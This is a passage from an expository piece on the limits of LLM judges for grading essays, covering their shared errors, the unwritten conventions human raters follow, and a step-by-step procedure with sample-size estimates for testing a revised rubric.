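Checking for disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all make. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, describe a pitch to investors for an after-school tutoring company in China. Claude 4.5 Opus gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, praising its professional tone and confident projections. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge before writing their own rubrics, Claude lowered its score to 6.5, GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, and Gemini still gave 9.9. The judges agreed much less because some of them had noticed a serious flaw.

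In the wider study, these three judges made 105,600 evaluations of texts written by 32 models. Making the judges recall knowledge and write their own rubrics lowered the average correlation between them from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts by DeepSeek-R1, and from 0.67 to 0.53 on texts by Qwen3-235B. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had agreed earlier largely because of surface features such as formatting. But the judges now had different rubrics as well as more knowledge, and different rubrics alone would lower agreement.

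A further comparison suggests that this mattered a great deal. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.70 when the judges wrote their own criteria under five shared headings, such as content and style, but only 0.22 and 0.25 when their rubrics were entirely separate. The paper elsewhere gives 0.43 instead of 0.22 for what seems to be the same method, and doesn't explain the difference. Shared headings therefore accounted for about 62% of the agreement. Some of that is the intended effect of a rubric, since raters who assess different qualities have no reason to agree. The study had no human ratings, so it can't show which scores were more accurate overall.

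Using more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the scores of their LLM judges, which agreed with one another about as well as people did but less well with people. The table compares these averages with the average rating of two people. The correlations are calculated from angles in their results. The last column shows the highest correlation that a perfect measure of what the people have in common could reach, √(2r/(1 + r)), where r is the correlation between two people.

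| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One other person | Perfect measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Five judges did better than one extra person on task quality, whose requirements raters could check, but slightly worse on the other two criteria. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match one person, but they assume that the benefit of each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor. Averages usually converge more slowly than that. Under the standard formula, 1/r² for a panel of k judges is linear in 1/k, and an unlimited panel would reach about 0.44 on linguistic acceptability and 0.47 on hallucinations. That is slightly better than one person but still far below 0.73, so there is still evidence that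 the judges share an error.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In a separate set of medical questions, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the three most similar pairs of judges each paired models from different vendors. On the same questions, training three open models on human ratings more than tripled the spread of their scores, but raised their average correlation with human ratings only from 0.08 to 0.13.

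### Conventions that nobody wrote down

Judges can also agree on a sensible reading of the text but miss something the human raters knew. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for such cases in seven benchmarks with human labels. They compared LLM judges with decision models, which choose from a fixed set of answers without writing text.

The clearest case is a set of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. A grammar rating of 3 out of 5 means "some errors", and a 2 means "many errors". The human raters had trained on essays by similar pupils, so they probably knew how many errors were typical. Three LLM judges and Jev, a decision model, had only the rating descriptions. On average, they rated grammar one to two levels lower than the human raters did, and they matched the human label at most 19% of the time. The human raters matched each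 other about half the time.

The judges mostly rated too strictly, rather than misjudging which essays were better. Adding one level to every rating raised exact agreement from 13–30% to 47–60% across all six essay qualities. (These figures include a second way of getting ratings from Jev.) If its judges show the same pattern, the school needs to add sample essays or describe the pupils, because rewriting disputed clauses would not address the cause.

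Other conventions are harder to guess. In USR Topical-Chat, which Han and Kim also used, one criterion is whether a chatbot's reply makes good use of a given fact. Some conversations contain only a placeholder where the fact should be. Human raters passed all 18 sampled replies to those conversations, while Jev failed 16. The LLM judges' explanations show that they detected the missing fact. An editor that sees only such verdicts and explanations cannot work out that people had passed these replies.

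The LLM judges sometimes followed the rubric more closely than the human raters did. The rubric reserved the top rating for factual accuracy for entirely accurate answers, but two of three human raters gave it to an answer that said LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. The judges rated the answer lower because most such televisions use the diodes only to light a liquid crystal display from behind. Low agreement with the human labels therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judges were wrong.

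The judges also tended to make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 ratings where Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label. The LLM judges' verdicts on these matched Jev's 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. A majority vote would have confirmed nearly all of these ratings, and a search for rubric clauses that the judges disagreed on would have missed them.

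Rao and Callison-Burch identified the possible conventions by studying the judges' errors, but did not test whether adding them to the text would help. A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, read the same descriptions of the pupils' essays and matched the human labels 47–51% of the time, almost as often as the human raters matched each other. The lack of these conventions in the text therefore can't fully explain the other judges' strictness.

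### Testing a revised rubric

A school can still use disagreement between judges to find clauses worth discussing. It then needs people to decide what those clauses should mean, and a test that could show that the revision failed. It could proceed as follows:

1. The people responsible for the rubric write down the intended reading of each disputed clause, with a reason, before they see how any new wording affects the ratings.
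2. They set aside essays for the final test. None of these may help to find the disputed clauses or serve as examples.
3. They prepare a control version in which the same editor, with the same instructions, rewrites an equal number of other clauses.
4. At least two people learn the intended reading and independently rate the test essays without seeing the judges' ratings.
5. The same LLM judges rate the same essays several times with the original, revised and control versions.
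6. The school reports agreement between judges, between people, and between judges and people separately for each criterion.
7. It checks how often the judges used each rating option with each version.

Old human ratings may be the wrong standard for testing a revised rubric. If the school has decided that spelling no longer counts towards clarity, LLM judges using a good revision should agree less with teachers who counted it. New raters need the reasons and examples from the discussion as well as the revised text, because with the text alone they might misread it in the same way as the judges. If they still disagree with one another, the school may need response sets or a "maybe" option before it can judge the revision fairly.

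The control should ideally include several random selections of clauses, each with its own rewrite, since a single selection can do well by chance. The school should also compare each judge with the human ratings, not just the average of all the judges. In the earlier calculation, removing random error raised the average's correlation with the human ratings by less than 2%, but it would raise a single judge's correlation by about 6%.

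Suppose the revision corrects the judge's verdict on 10% of essays but introduces an error on another 5%. The school needs about 470 test essays for an 80% chance of detecting that net improvement. People would only have to rate the 70 or so essays on which the two versions' verdicts differ, because essays that get the same verdict from both can't affect the difference in accuracy. The school would still need ratings on a random sample to measure the judge's overall accuracy and how well people agree with each other.

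| Agreement between judges | Agreement with people | What probably happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | Rises more than with the control | The judges moved towards the intended reading |
| Rises | No clear change | The judges share a reading that may not be the intended one, or the test is too small to show a gain |
| Rises | Falls | The new wording led the judges to the wrong reading |
| Falls | Rises | Some judges adopted the intended reading and others didn't |

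In the last case, the school should keep working on the new wording even though agreement fell. This can happen when, as with the tutoring pitch, two judges notice the problem and the third doesn't.

The pass rates show whether the revision made the criterion too easy or too hard. A jump from 60% to 98% may be right if the old wording was much too strict, but people have to confirm this by reading some of the essays that changed from fail to pass.

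The ordinary sample may contain few essays that should fail, so the school should add some. It can have someone write essays that satisfy a criterion's wording but defeat its purpose, as Roy and colleagues did with chatbot answers. For the clarity criterion, one such essay might repeat a single claim in every paragraph, making its argument easy for any pupil to follow. Teachers would have to decide whether that essay should pass. The school should report the results for these added essays separately, as in a pilot.
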